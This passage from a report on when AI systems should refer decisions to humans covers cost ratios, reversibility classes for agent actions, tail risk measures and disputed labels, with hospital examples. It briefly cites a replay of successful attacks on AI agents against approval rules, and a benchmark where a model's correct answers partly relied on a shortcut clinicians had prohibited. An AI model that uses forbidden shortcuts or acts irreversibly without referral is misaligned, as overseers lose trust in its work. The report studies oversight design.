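| Act now, damage can be undone for a net loss of 2 | +10 | −2 | 5.2 |
| Refer first | +9 | −1 | 5 |

Suppose an AI system must decide whether to refer a case with a 40% risk of damage. Referral is the better choice if the damage is permanent, but not if people can undo it. The initial damage is the same either way, so a metric based only on initial severity would treat the two cases alike. Let R be the cost of a missed referral, and let every referral cost 1, whether or not the case needed it. The system should then refer when the risk exceeds 1/R, instead of the 1/(1 + R) that would apply if only unnecessary referrals had a cost. With R set to 10 for permanent damage and 2 for reversible damage, the thresholds are 10% and 50%, and the 40% risk falls between them. R should therefore measure the harm that remains after people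 have repaired what they can.

Staff can repair a bad action only if they notice it in time. If they notice with probability d, the expected harm of a bad action is 2d + 10(1 − d). Referral is better when that exceeds 2.5, which happens when d is below about 94%. Since nobody may be watching the cases an AI doesn't refer, a hospital shouldn't assume that its staff will catch nearly every mistake.

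Economists developed this reasoning for decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, argued that uncertainty about environmental costs can justify restricting an activity, and used the term *quasi-option value* for the benefit of keeping a choice open while learning more. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered whether to destroy public forests for a ring road around Paris. He proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk.

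Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a simple model with two periods. A planner can develop a piece of land now or later, development is permanent, and the uncertainty disappears at the start of the second period. If B₀ is the later benefit of preserving the land and B₁ the later benefit of developing it, then

quasi-option value = E[max(B₀, B₁)] − max(E[B₀], E[B₁]).

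The first term is the average result of choosing after learning the facts, and the second is the result of choosing the option with the better average beforehand. For the AI's action, B₀ is 0 and B₁ is either +10 or −10. The first term is 0.6 × 10 = 6 and the second is 2, so the quasi-option value is 4, well above the reviewer's cost of 1. The quasi-option value is never negative, because someone who learns more can still make the choice they would have made otherwise.

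The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, lists three necessary conditions for this value: uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. If the reviewer knew no more than the AI, referral would be worth only 2 − 1 = 1, and acting now would be better. Sometimes the information will come from events rather than a reviewer. If a sedated patient will be able to speak tomorrow and the action can safely wait, the AI should hold it until then.

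When the AI fails to refer a value question, the person affected can lose the chance to decide, as well as information. If the AI wrongly books the frail man's operation, he can still cancel it and decide for himself until the surgeon operates. After that, he has lost the choice even if the operation went well.

The size of quasi-option value varies, and few studies have measured it. In one study of Costa Rican forests that the OECD describes, it mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* also finds that the irreversibility effect does not hold when people are sufficiently unwilling to shift benefits between periods.

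### Classes of reversibility

An organisation can't calculate a quasi-option value for every action, so several recent proposals sort actions into classes. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts AI agents' actions into four classes: those that change nothing, those with an exact inverse, those that people can compensate for, and those that are irreversible. Zhai, Li and Wang point out that better planning can't reverse a settled payment, but developers can design tools with an undo function or move irreversible steps later in a task. Moving those steps later gives staff more time to catch a missed referral.

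Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, use five classes, each with a default policy. The hospital examples are hypothetical.

| Class | Hospital example | Default policy |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Reading the appointment list | Act |
| Restorable | Editing a private draft with a saved copy | Act, then notify someone |
| Compensable | Booking a taxi that staff can cancel for a small fee | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
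| Hard to recover | Removing a nurse's access to records | Ask each time |
| Irreversible | Sending a diagnosis to a relative | Never act alone |

The classes don't replace severity, because a compensable action can still do serious harm before anyone compensates for it. The boundaries between the classes are also open to dispute. Zhai and colleagues treat a sent email as compensable, since the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi treat intentionally sending content to outsiders as irreversible, even if someone can delete the message.

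They applied their classes to 536 software tools, and one of them then reviewed a sample of 150 with AI help. He rated 148, agreed with the original label for 75 and chose a less reversible class for 67. He put 65 of the sampled tools in the irreversible class, compared with 34 under the original labels. This suggests that a rule covering "irreversible actions" could be much broader or narrower than its users expect, though the review wasn't an independent test because he mostly approved ratings that an AI had proposed.

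Whether people can undo an action also depends on what happens after it. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a saved copy of a file removed an AI agent's edit but also erased a colleague's later work. A method that merged the versions kept the colleague's work if the edits were in separate paragraphs, but it could not complete the undo if they were on the same line. A missed referral may therefore do little harm in the first few minutes and much more once other people have built on the agent's work.

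### Different ratios in one score

The simplest way to include reversibility in a metric is to use separate cost ratios for reversible and irreversible misses. Suppose the hospital sets R at 5 for misses that staff can correct and at 200 for irreversible ones. In one week, system A has ten misses, one of them irreversible, and system B has three, two of them irreversible.

- A costs (9 × 5) + (1 × 200) + 100 unneeded referrals = 345.
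- B costs (1 × 5) + (2 × 200) + 240 unneeded referrals = 645.

With a single ratio of 50, A would have cost 600 and B 390, so separating the classes reverses the ranking. But the ranking now depends on a handful of cases. If three of A's ten misses are irreversible the following week and none of B's three are, A costs 735 and B costs 255.

If A averages one irreversible miss a week and these misses occur at random, they alone give its weekly cost a standard deviation of 200. The hospital would need 100 weeks of data to reduce the standard error of the average to 20. Choosing a smaller ratio would make the score vary less, but it would misstate the harm. It's better to test each system on several hundred irreversible cases, then weight the miss rate by how often such cases arise on the wards.

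A hospital could go further and estimate a ratio for every case, using the severity of a mistake, the cost of repairing it and the chance that someone will notice in time. This would distinguish a message that staff can recall from one that a patient has already acted on. But the estimates add another source of error, and a vendor who supplied them could improve its own score by setting low costs for the cases its system tends to miss. The hospital should set the costs itself before it sees the system's decisions.

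### Tail measures

A model that performs well on average can still make rare, disastrous errors. *Beyond P-Values* (2026) gives the example of models that predict deaths in intensive care. They may make extreme errors for a few unusual patients, affecting decisions about whether to escalate their care.

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average loss in a chosen worst share of cases. *Value at risk* is the loss at which that share begins. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) explains that value at risk limits how often failures occur but not how severe they are.

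*Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that scores 0 in 4% of runs, 0.5 in 8% and 1 in the rest. Its average score is 0.92, but its worst 10% of runs average 0.3, because they consist of the 4% that score 0 and another 6% that score 0.5. *SHARP* (2026) compares the social harms of language models mainly by their average risk on the worst 5% of prompts.

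This measure can give badly wrong results for referral. The table compares the hospital's options at R = 20, where A and B have the same total cost. The worst 5% of cases is 50 a week.

| Option | Total weekly cost | Average cost in the worst 50 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Never refer | 1,000 | 20 |
| System A | 300 | 4.8 |
| System B | 300 | 2.1 |
| Refer everything | 950 | 1 |

Referring everything scores best on the tail measure at any R above 1, because the measure ignores most of the unneeded referrals. B makes 240 of them, but the measure counts only the worst 50 cases, which are B's three misses and 47 of its unneeded referrals.

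The hospital can avoid this by applying CVaR only to the harm from misses and counting staff time in full. But A has only ten misses, so they all fall in the worst 50 cases. CVaR is then 20 times the average harm and ranks systems in the same order. Bourigault and colleagues prove a general version of this for failures rarer than the chosen tail. To learn more from CVaR than from the average, the hospital would have to use a narrower tail, such as the worst 0.1%, which is one case a week.

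Testers can concentrate on the situations where the worst failures begin. Bourigault and colleagues use a small pilot to estimate which steps contribute most to uncertainty about the tail of worst outcomes, then run more tests on those steps. On a simulated task in which an agent walks beside a cliff, this reduced the mean squared error of the estimate by 76% compared with running the whole task repeatedly for the same amount of testing. The tester must be able to start from any chosen step, which is easier in a simulation than on a hospital ward.

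Missing outcomes are a harder problem. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) gives an example in which evaluators know the outcomes of only a quarter of cases, half of them positive. A system that always predicts "yes" and one that always predicts "no" perform equally well on those cases. If every hidden outcome is negative, the average loss in the worst half of all cases is 1 for "yes" and 0.25 for "no". If every hidden outcome is positive, the figures are reversed. More data of the same kind would not settle which system is better. A hospital that checks only referred cases has the same problem, because it never finds out which of the other cases should have been referred.

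### Actions that always need a human

Some organisations may prefer a rule that an AI must never take certain actions alone. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) grades twelve classes of action, from reading data to creating other agents, and gives each agent a permitted set and a prohibited set. It grades moving funds and filing regulatory reports as irreversible.

A hard rule in effect gives a miss an unlimited cost. As R grows, the threshold 1/(1 + R) approaches zero, so the system must refer any case with even a tiny chance of needing a human. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves a related result for an agent that learns as it works and can make irreparable errors. In the worst case, the agent either keeps asking its mentor for help or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

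The simplest reply is to apply the rule to a short list of actions and use finite ratios for everything else. If 20 of the hospital's 1,000 weekly cases involved an action on the list, the rule would add at most 20 referrals. The burden grows quickly as the list gets longer. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded runs of AI agents to see how often different rules would have required approval. The first column covers 1,209 runs without an attack, and the second covers 29 successful attacks that the researchers could trace to a particular action.

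| Rule | Approval requests in harmless runs | Harmful actions stopped for approval |
|---|---|---|
| Stop high-severity actions | 1,087 | 9 of 29 |
| Stop every action that changes something | 1,895 | 18 of 29 |
| Stop actions by reversibility and possible data leaks | 1,904 | 29 of 29 |

The third rule stopped 11 more attacks than the second with nine more requests, but all 11 depended on treating the retrieval of a web page as a possible leak. The third rule also required approval for about 22% of actions in harmless runs. Nobody answered these requests, so the replay doesn't show how many harmful actions a tired user would have approved. In the previous section's example, reviewers recognised 81% of needed cases at system A's load. If they did no better with irreversible actions, a hard rule would still let nearly a fifth of the mistakes through.

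Another reply is that an agent can learn when it no longer needs to ask. Plaut and colleagues show that both the rate of asking and the extra risk compared with the mentor can fall to zero if the mentor's policy is learnable and advice about one case is nearly as good for similar cases. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that also have to earn high rewards. The assumption about similar cases is plausible for many medical facts but much less so for value questions, because two patients with the same illness may want different things, and the first patient's answers can't replace asking the second.

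The hospital could also reject an unlimited cost. It already accepts small risks of irreversible harm whenever a surgeon operates, so a very large but finite cost ratio may describe its priorities better. Staff would then keep some time for less serious cases that are much more likely to need them.

### When waiting does the damage

The examples so far assume that the chance to act survives the review. Suppose instead that delay destroys it with probability w. Referral in the first example is then worth 6(1 − w) − 1, and acting at once is better if w is above 50%. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) accordingly distinguishes the value of learning while a choice stays open from the net value of postponing.

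Kidneys from deceased donors deteriorate while hospitals decide whether to accept them. In the United States, an organisation offers each kidney to patients in a set order. If it expects the search to take too long, it can place the kidney out of sequence, but this bypasses people higher on the list. In 2023, nearly 30% of recovered kidneys were never transplanted. In *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026) built a system that recommends one of the two routes or refers the decision to a human.

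The system estimates p, the probability that a patient within the first 100 places in the order will accept the kidney. Keeping a hard-to-place kidney in sequence costs 1, because the kidney may go to waste. Sending an easily placed one out of sequence costs β, the study's preference parameter, because it bypasses people unnecessarily. The expected cost is 1 − p for keeping the kidney in sequence and βp for sending it out, so it should stay in sequence when p is at least 1/(1 + β), which is two-thirds at β = 0.5. This threshold has the same form as the referral threshold, but β compares two routes and doesn't include the cost of a referral.

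The system refers a kidney when uncertainty about p could change the recommendation. Two models separately group similar kidneys and calculate a 99% confidence interval for each group's p. A model recommends staying in sequence if the whole interval is above two-thirds, and the other route if the whole interval is below. One group's interval was 49% to 71%, which includes two-thirds, so the model gave no recommendation. The system refers the kidney if neither model gives a recommendation or if they disagree.

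On 21,574 test kidneys with β at 0.5, the system referred 6.5% and resolved the rest. The study used XGBoost, a more complex machine-learning model, in place of a human reviewer, and it was correct on 70% of the referred kidneys. The study therefore shows how many decisions would reach people, but not whether people would decide better or how much the kidneys would deteriorate while people decided.

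The interval rule also didn't reliably pick out the hardest cases. The system did not refer 3,060 kidneys for which only one of its models gave a recommendation. XGBoost was right about only 66% of these, a lower rate than for the kidneys the system referred. The system's recommendations for them were right 57–61% of the time, depending on the model.

A confidence interval measures how precisely the data estimate a group's average, not how much the kidneys in that group differ. One group had an interval of 49.9% to 66.3%, with the lower end just below the threshold, so the system would send its kidneys out of sequence even though more than half would probably find an early taker. With more data, the intervals would narrow and the system would refer fewer kidneys, even if individual outcomes stayed as hard to predict.

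The rule also leaves out the cost of delay. A reviewer who could always find the right route would save the smaller of 1 − p and βp. At β = 0.5, this saving reaches its maximum of one-third at the threshold. If a review cost 0.2, including the expected damage from waiting, it would be worthwhile only for kidneys with a p between 40% and 80%. If it cost more than one-third, the system should never refer. The damage from waiting depends on whether offers continue in sequence during the review. If they do, a short review may do very little harm, but if they stop, the review delays the kidney whichever route the reviewer chooses.

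## Counting missed referrals when the need for referral is contested

The hospital's weekly figures include 50 value questions that needed a human. To get that count, an evaluator has to judge whether each case needed a human. The evaluator then checks the AI system's decision whether to refer the case against this judgement, called the *reference label*. No later event can settle the label of a value question, and people who agree on all the facts of a case can still disagree about its label.

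### Four meanings of a needed referral

Suppose an 84-year-old woman is ready to leave hospital after a fall. The AI reads her notes and books her a place in a rehabilitation unit instead of sending her home to her flat with visiting carers. Afterwards the hospital asks ten experienced members of staff what they would have chosen. Seven say the unit and three say the flat. The woman says she would have chosen the unit too, but she is angry that nobody asked her. The nurse on duty would have asked her and then booked the same unit.

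| A case needed a human if... | In this case | Label |
|---|---|---|
| the AI's answer was wrong | The answer matched the majority's choice and her own | Not needed |
| informed people disagree about the answer | Staff split seven to three | Needed |
| the affected person wanted to decide | She did | Needed |
| a human would have changed the outcome | The nurse would have booked the same unit | Not needed |

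Chow's rule and most work on learning to defer use the first definition. It suits fraud and river temperatures, where the right answer eventually becomes known. For a value question, evaluators usually have to treat the majority's choice as the right answer, so the three dissenters never affect the label.

*Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions* (2018) uses the second definition. It trains models to predict from a patient's data which cases doctors will disagree on, so that those patients can get a second opinion. Predicting disagreement directly worked significantly better than inferring it from the uncertainty of a diagnostic classifier. Under this definition, most of the moral dilemmas that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave to language models would probably count as needing a human. But the definition misses choices that a patient wants to make herself even though every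 doctor would make them the same way.

The third definition comes closest to the claim to decide described in the first section, but it is hard to observe because asking every patient in advance is itself a referral, and asking afterwards risks hindsight bias. Evaluators therefore tend to use stand-ins. For *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) had three computer-science students label 156 short scenarios in which an AI agent could act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Twelve pairs of scenarios differed only in whether the user had requested the action. For example, the agent is about to move a meeting after the user either told it to do so or only asked it to look for conflicts.

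When the user had not requested the action, all ten models in the study acted 78 to 100 percentage points less often. The share of student votes for acting fell only from 81% to 53%, and a majority of students still favoured acting in eight of the twelve unrequested cases. A model that always checks before doing something unrequested therefore makes eight unneeded referrals by the students' labels, but a user who wanted to be asked would consider all eight needed.

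The fourth definition appeals to a manager who wants to know what staff time achieves, but it depends on who is on duty. If that night's nurse sent everyone home without asking, the woman's case would become a needed referral, although nothing about her or the AI's answer had changed. The definition also counts changes for the worse as well as improvements.

The third definition best suits the hospital's value questions, which are referred because someone has a claim to decide them. Disagreement among staff is a reasonable substitute when nobody can ask the patient.

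### Label errors when needed cases are rare

Even people who share a definition make mistakes when they apply it. Suppose the hospital's labellers mislabel 5% of the cases that need a human and 5% of those that don't. On average, they correctly label 47.5 of the 50 value questions as needing a human, but they also give that label to 47.5 of the 950 routine cases. Half of the 95 cases they label as needing a human are therefore routine.

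At R = 20, these errors change the cost of every option:

| Option | Cost with correct labels | Cost with 5% label error |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect system | 0 | 952.5 |
| System A | 300 | 1,137 |
| System B | 300 | 997 |
| Refer everything | 950 | 905 |
| Never refer | 1,000 | 1,900 |

The perfect system keeps the 47.5 routine cases wrongly listed as needing referral, which adds 950 to its measured cost. It also refers 2.5 value questions that the labellers missed, which adds 2.5. Referring everything appears to have a lower cost than making no mistakes. Systems A and B, whose true costs are equal, now differ by 140 units.

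Referring everything scores better than the perfect system because the label error rate is higher than the referral threshold. A case that certainly doesn't need a human still has a 5% chance of being labeled as needing one, and at R = 20, referring a case lowers the expected cost if that chance is above 4.8%. A higher cost ratio requires more accurate labels. At R = 100, an error rate of 1% would be enough for referring everything to score better than the perfect system.

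When few cases need a human, label errors also make a system appear to miss a larger share of them than it does. The perfect system appears to catch only half of the needed cases, 47.5 of 95. If 500 of the 1,000 cases needed a human, it would appear to catch 95%, and if only ten did, 16%. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* shows the same pattern in medicine, where the gap between a test's true and measured sensitivity shrinks as the disease becomes more common. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* considers a classifier that is right on 80% of each class. With imperfect labels and very unequal classes, its Matthews correlation coefficient, a score on which 0 means no better than chance, can be close to 0.

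Nearly all of the perfect system's cost comes from routine cases wrongly marked as needing a human, so a second group of labellers could reduce it by rechecking only the 95 cases marked that way. If they also err 5% of the time, independently of the first group, the cost falls from 952.5 to about 52. However, the second group also wrongly removes about 2.4 real value questions from the list, in addition to the 2.5 that the first group missed, and a system is not penalised for keeping any of these instead of referring them.

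### Votes, graded labels and reliability

More labellers per case give more information, but the benefit depends on how the evaluator combines their votes. In *An artificial intelligence model of whole-slide pathology specimens*, six specialists examined 73 skin samples to distinguish a cancer from a wart. They were unanimous on 43 and split three to three on five. A *graded label* records such splits as g, the share of the panel who say a case needs a human. Keeping the case then costs gR, and referring it costs 1 − g.

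Graded labels preserve careless errors as well as disagreement. The cost is proportional to the votes, so the graded score is the average of the scores produced by each labeller's labels alone. With three labellers who each err 5% of the time, the perfect system still has an expected cost of 952.5.

A model of the labellers' reliability does better. Because 5% of cases need a human, the odds that a given case does are 1 to 19 before any votes. If each labeller errs independently 5% of the time, each vote for "needs a human" multiplies those odds by 0.95/0.05, or 19, and each vote against divides them by 19.

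| Votes for "needs a human" | Probability if labellers err 5% of the time | Probability if they err 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | Under 0.001% | 0.08% |
| 1 of 3 | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| 2 of 3 | 50% | 17% |
| 3 of 3 | 99.7% | 77% |

The evaluator can use these probabilities in place of labels and calculate each system's expected cost. With three labellers who err 5% of the time, the methods compare as follows at R = 20:

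| Scoring method | Perfect system | Refer everything |
|---|---|---|
| One labeller, or the share of three votes | 952.5 | 905 |
| Majority of three | 138 | 943 |
| Reliability model | 81 | 950 |

The reliability model needs an error rate, but *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* explains that this often can't be estimated from the data without further assumptions. Three yes/no results can combine in only eight ways, which is too few to estimate how common the disease is, how accurate each test is and how often the tests make the same mistakes. A hospital could show labellers some cases twice, but this would reveal inconsistency, not a mistake they make every time.

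The model also assumes that when raters disagree, at least one of them has made an error. But two nurses who both consider either label reasonable may choose opposite labels without either making a mistake. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) compares the usual forced choice with a form on which raters mark every answer they consider reasonable. On that form, both nurses would mark both labels, and the evaluator could tell a borderline case from a careless rating.

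Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, applied a reliability model to photographs of skin problems, which a classifier had to match to 419 conditions. Several dermatologists had ranked the conditions they thought possible for each case. Earlier work combined these rankings into one list and treated the top condition as the truth. The new method has four steps:

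1. Choose how far to trust the dermatologists.
2. Draw many possible sets of probabilities for the 419 conditions, all compatible with the rankings. The lower the trust, the more the draws differ.
3. Note which condition comes top in each draw.
4. Score the classifier by how often its three suggestions include the top condition, averaged over draws and cases.

For one growth, some of the six dermatologists favoured melanoma and others favoured a harmless cluster of blood vessels. A classifier whose suggestions left out melanoma was right in 70% of the draws, and one whose suggestions included both diagnoses was right in all of them. Under a different statistical model of the rankings, the figures were 52% and 99%.

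At a medium level of trust, at least a quarter of the cases had a significantly uncertain top condition. Classifier accuracy varied by up to 4% between the most and least favourable draws, and the single-label method usually overstated accuracy. Many cases remained uncertain even after the researchers grouped the conditions into low, medium and high risk. This uncertainty affects referral because the risk level determines whether to send someone to a specialist.

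Stutz and colleagues report results over a range of trust levels because they had no good way to choose one. Two dermatologists who looked at the most uncertain cases attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or unclear images and little of it to mistakes.

Their measure of certainty suits medical facts better than value questions. As the number of labellers grows, the draws converge and certainty approaches 100%, even if opinion has settled at 60% to 40%. For a diagnosis, this means the evaluator knows which condition experts consider most likely. But when the question is how someone should live after a fall, a lasting 60–40 split is a reason to ask that person. An evaluator who uses the second definition should therefore keep the size of the split.

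### Results for each group of raters

A split may also follow group lines. Suppose the hospital's patients label the same 1,000 cases and say that 120 needed a human, while staff say 50. These figures are invented:

| Labels from | System | Missed | Unneeded | Cost at R = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | A | 10 | 100 | 300 |
| Staff | B | 3 | 240 | 300 |
| Patients | A | 60 | 80 | 1,280 |
| Patients | B | 25 | 192 | 692 |

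If the hospital pooled the votes of nine staff and three patients, the pooled labels would nearly always match the staff's, and the tie would remain. Reporting results for each group separately shows that B is much better by the patients' standard and no worse by the staff's. The two groups may also disagree about R, which is a separate problem from disagreement about labels.

Few organisations can ask every group about every case. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) estimate the missing answers by predicting how each labeller would judge a new case. They used 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five people from a pool of 17,280. The user specifies the make-up of a jury, usually of twelve people, by characteristics such as gender, race or politics. The system then draws many juries that fit the description, predicts each juror's rating, averages the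 ratings within each jury and reports the median of those averages.

On a scale from 0 to 4, jury learning's predictions for individual labellers were off by 0.61 on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier that gives everyone the same prediction. The ordinary classifier's average error was 1.12 for Black labellers and 0.83 for Asian labellers. Jury learning's average errors for the same groups were 0.65 and 0.62.

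Gordon and colleagues also asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries, and analysed 16 of the juries. The share of non-white members in these juries was 2.9 times that among the original labellers, and using the juries changed 14% of the classifications. Jury learning requires someone to state whose labels count, but it doesn't justify their choice. For the hospital, predicted patients would be useful for finding cases worth discussing with real ones, but a poor substitute for asking them, since an average error of 0.61 on a five-point scale is large for a borderline case.

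### A separate label for ambiguous cases

Evaluators can also make ambiguity one of the possible right answers. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu et al., 2026) tests AI agents that audit hospital records. It has 25 types of question, each applied to 30 patients. One is whether a patient developed an acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent must answer "yes", "no", "lack of data" or "medically ambiguous". "Lack of data" is right if, for instance, nobody took a blood sample in those 48 hours. "Medically ambiguous" is right if the patient is on long-term dialysis, because the usual blood thresholds then don't apply.

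Clinicians reviewed these conditions before anyone labelled a case, so a case is labelled ambiguous because it meets written criteria, not because a vote was split. Three AI models then applied the criteria to all 750 cases. They agreed on 556, split two to one on 183 and gave three different answers on 11. The majority answer became the label for the 183, and clinicians decided only the remaining 11.

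When clinicians checked a sample, they agreed with all 46 unanimous labels but only 18 of the 24 majority labels. If that 75% agreement rate holds for all 183 majority labels, about 46 of the benchmark's labels, or 6%, are wrong. The true figure could be higher, because the clinicians judged from the models' reports and did not search the records themselves. On a smaller set of 25 cases, two clinicians agreed with each other 80% of the time.

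Chatrath and colleagues measure the two referral errors separately. *Over-commitment* is the share of cases labelled as unresolvable on which the agent answers "yes" or "no" anyway, and *over-abstention* is the share of resolvable cases on which it declines to decide. All 16 systems had a higher rate of over-commitment (21.3% to 55.3%) than of over-abstention (7.3% to 16.5%).

The published percentages imply that 150 cases called for abstention and 600 did not, which is enough to calculate costs:

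| System | Accuracy | Over-commitment | Over-abstention | Cost at R = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7% | 21.3% | 11.2% | 227 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% | 32.0% | 10.5% | 303 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.1% | 38.7% | 7.7% | 336 |
| MiniMax M3 | 65.9% | 55.3% | 10.5% | 478 |

GPT-5.5 was the most accurate of the 16 models, but Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest referral cost at any R of 1 or more. That result is weaker because both models were among the three that produced the labels, and because about a fifth of Gemini's correct answers relied on a shortcut that the benchmark's clinicians had prohibited.

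A label error of 6% does limited harm here because a fifth of the cases call for abstention. The same procedure would produce the distortion described above on a ward where only 5% of cases call for it. Chatrath and colleagues could reduce the problem by publishing the three votes as graded labels, since a two-to-one split was a good sign that clinicians would disagree too.

### Kept cases that nobody checks

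All these remedies require someone to look at every case. In a working hospital, staff see the 140 cases that system A refers each week and find that 40 needed referral. Nobody looks at the 860 it keeps, so the records show no missed referrals.

Diagnostic researchers call this *verification bias*. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, one review of 112 studies in major medical journals found it in 54%. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, explain it with an imaginary cancer scan of 500 people:

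| Scan result | People | Had a biopsy | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among people who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But only a tenth of the people with normal scans had a biopsy. The standard correction, by Begg and Greenes, scales each group up to its full size, as in the last column. With this correction, the scan caught 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%. The correction assumes that only the scan result influenced who had a biopsy.

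The correction becomes unreliable when the checks find few missed cases. Among the 500 patients, the estimate would be 77% if two of the 40 biopsies after a normal scan had found cancer, and 87% if only one had.

Some kept cases come to light when patients complain, but complaints are a poor sample because patients who never learn that they had a choice won't complain about losing it. Using complaints for kept cases and staff review for referred ones also applies two standards, and *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* warns that the resulting bias can go in either direction. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans that also used two standards. Only 57 of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had the reference test, and the researchers used a different standard for the other 74.

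A random audit avoids both problems. Suppose the hospital draws 100 of A's 860 kept cases at random and reviewers find one miss. Each audited case represents 8.6 kept cases, so the estimate is 8.6 misses a week, close to the true ten. But the 95% interval runs from under 1 to about 47. At R = 20, A's weekly cost could therefore be anywhere from just over 100 to 1,040.

The relative error of such an estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of misses found. To reduce it to 20%, auditors have to find about 25 misses, which means reviewing about 2,150 kept cases. At 100 cases a week, that takes about five months.

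Auditing doubtful cases at a higher rate can make the estimated number of misses more precise, provided the hospital still audits enough of the other cases. Suppose 160 of the kept cases scored just below the threshold and contain eight of the ten misses, while the other 700 contain two. The hospital weights each audited case by one divided by its chance of selection. If it audits 50 cases from each group, the standard error is 6.5 misses, compared with 8.7 for a simple random audit of 100 kept cases. If it audits 80 doubtful cases and 20 others, the standard error is 8.7 again, because a single miss among the 20 would count as 35.

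Auditors also make labelling errors. If they wrongly label 5% of routine cases as misses, an audit of 100 kept cases will report about six misses, of which only about one is real, and the estimate of missed referrals will rise to 52 a week. A second reviewer should therefore check every apparent miss without knowing what the first reviewer decided.

An audit can also collect the labels for all four definitions. Reviewers can judge whether the AI was wrong and record their disagreements, and the hospital can ask patients whether they wanted to decide. To learn what a human would have done, the hospital can give staff a small random sample of the cases the AI would have kept, before the AI acts.

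### What survives without an agreed definition

People who can't agree on a definition may still agree on which system to buy if one has a lower cost than the others under all four definitions. Rankings can also vary less than scores. In DelegationBench, the choice of annotator changed a model's agreement score by up to 25.3 points, but the order of the ten models stayed much the same, with rank correlations between 0.83 and 0.98. However, the three annotators were all computer-science students, and the rankings might have been less stable if the agents' users had supplied the labels.

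Whether a case needs a human can't depend on how the evaluator words the question, so a model that changes its decision when the question is reworded must be wrong at least once. Pochampally put the same 48 decisions to each model in five equivalent formats, and one small model, GPT-OSS-20B, acted 52.5 percentage points more often in one format than in another. Whatever the right decisions are, its error rates in those two formats must add up to at least 52.5%, so they average at least 26%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the most consistent model, the same calculation gives about 2%. These figures are only lower bounds, since a system that never refers anything would score zero however many referrals it missed.

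An evaluator can detect that failure with pairs of cases that differ in one respect. For example, staff may disagree about whether an AI should book a patient's rehabilitation place on its own, but all accept that it has more reason to ask if the patient has written that she is desperate to go home. The evaluator can then check whether the AI refers the case with that statement more often than the case without it, without having to decide whether either case needs referral.

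DelegationBench has 48 such pairs, which vary whether the user requested the action, what is at stake, whether anyone can undo it and who will see it. The ten models responded in the expected direction in 46–71% of the pairs. Pochampally also wrote a simple rule that looks for risky words, such as those about deletion. The rule agreed with the annotators' labels more often than eight of the ten models did, even though it mostly ignored the features that were supposed to matter and changed its decision in only nine of the 48 pairs.

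Good pairs are hard to write. A later review found that 13 of the 24 pairs about stakes and reversibility also changed something else, such as whether the task could succeed. Pairs also test only whether an AI responds to a difference, so an AI that refers 2% of ordinary cases and 4% of serious ones would pass. To decide whether 4% is enough, the hospital still needs a definition of a needed referral and a value for R.

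## Where cost ratios come from in practice

An organisation that needs a value for R can put a price on both errors, ask people for the ratio, have them choose between hypothetical systems, or infer it from past decisions. The answers can differ a hundredfold, partly because each method leaves out or exaggerates certain harms. In medicine, at least, organisations tend to choose the ratio openly. Techdirt's *How AI Can Lead To False Arrests & Wrongful Convictions* (2026) points out that systems that detect infections often accept more false alarms to avoid missing a contagious person, and that professional standards and ethics reviews apply to the decisions that follow.

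### Putting a price on each error

Money works best as a unit for comparing errors when both errors show up in the same accounts, as they do in a factory. Jiang and Yang (2026) consider a manufacturer deciding whether to approve a production process in *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples*. Approving a bad process leads to recalls and warranty claims, while rejecting a good one delays a launch. Their rule has the same form as the referral threshold. If the first error costs 19 times as much as the second, the manufacturer should approve the process only when it has at most a 5% chance of being below standard. Engineers often have only 20 to 50 samples, so to meet the 5% limit, the measured quality has to exceed the required level by about 1.64 standard errors.

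A hospital's accounts are less complete. Suppose 15 minutes of staff time costs $15 and dealing with a complaint about a missed referral costs $300. If every miss led to a complaint, R would be 20. If one miss in 50 also led to a legal claim of $50,000, the average miss would cost $1,300 and R would be about 87. Neither figure includes the harm to a patient who lost the chance to decide and never complained. Estimates in money will usually put R too low for value questions, because a lost choice seldom has a price, while staff time always does.

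### Asking for the ratio

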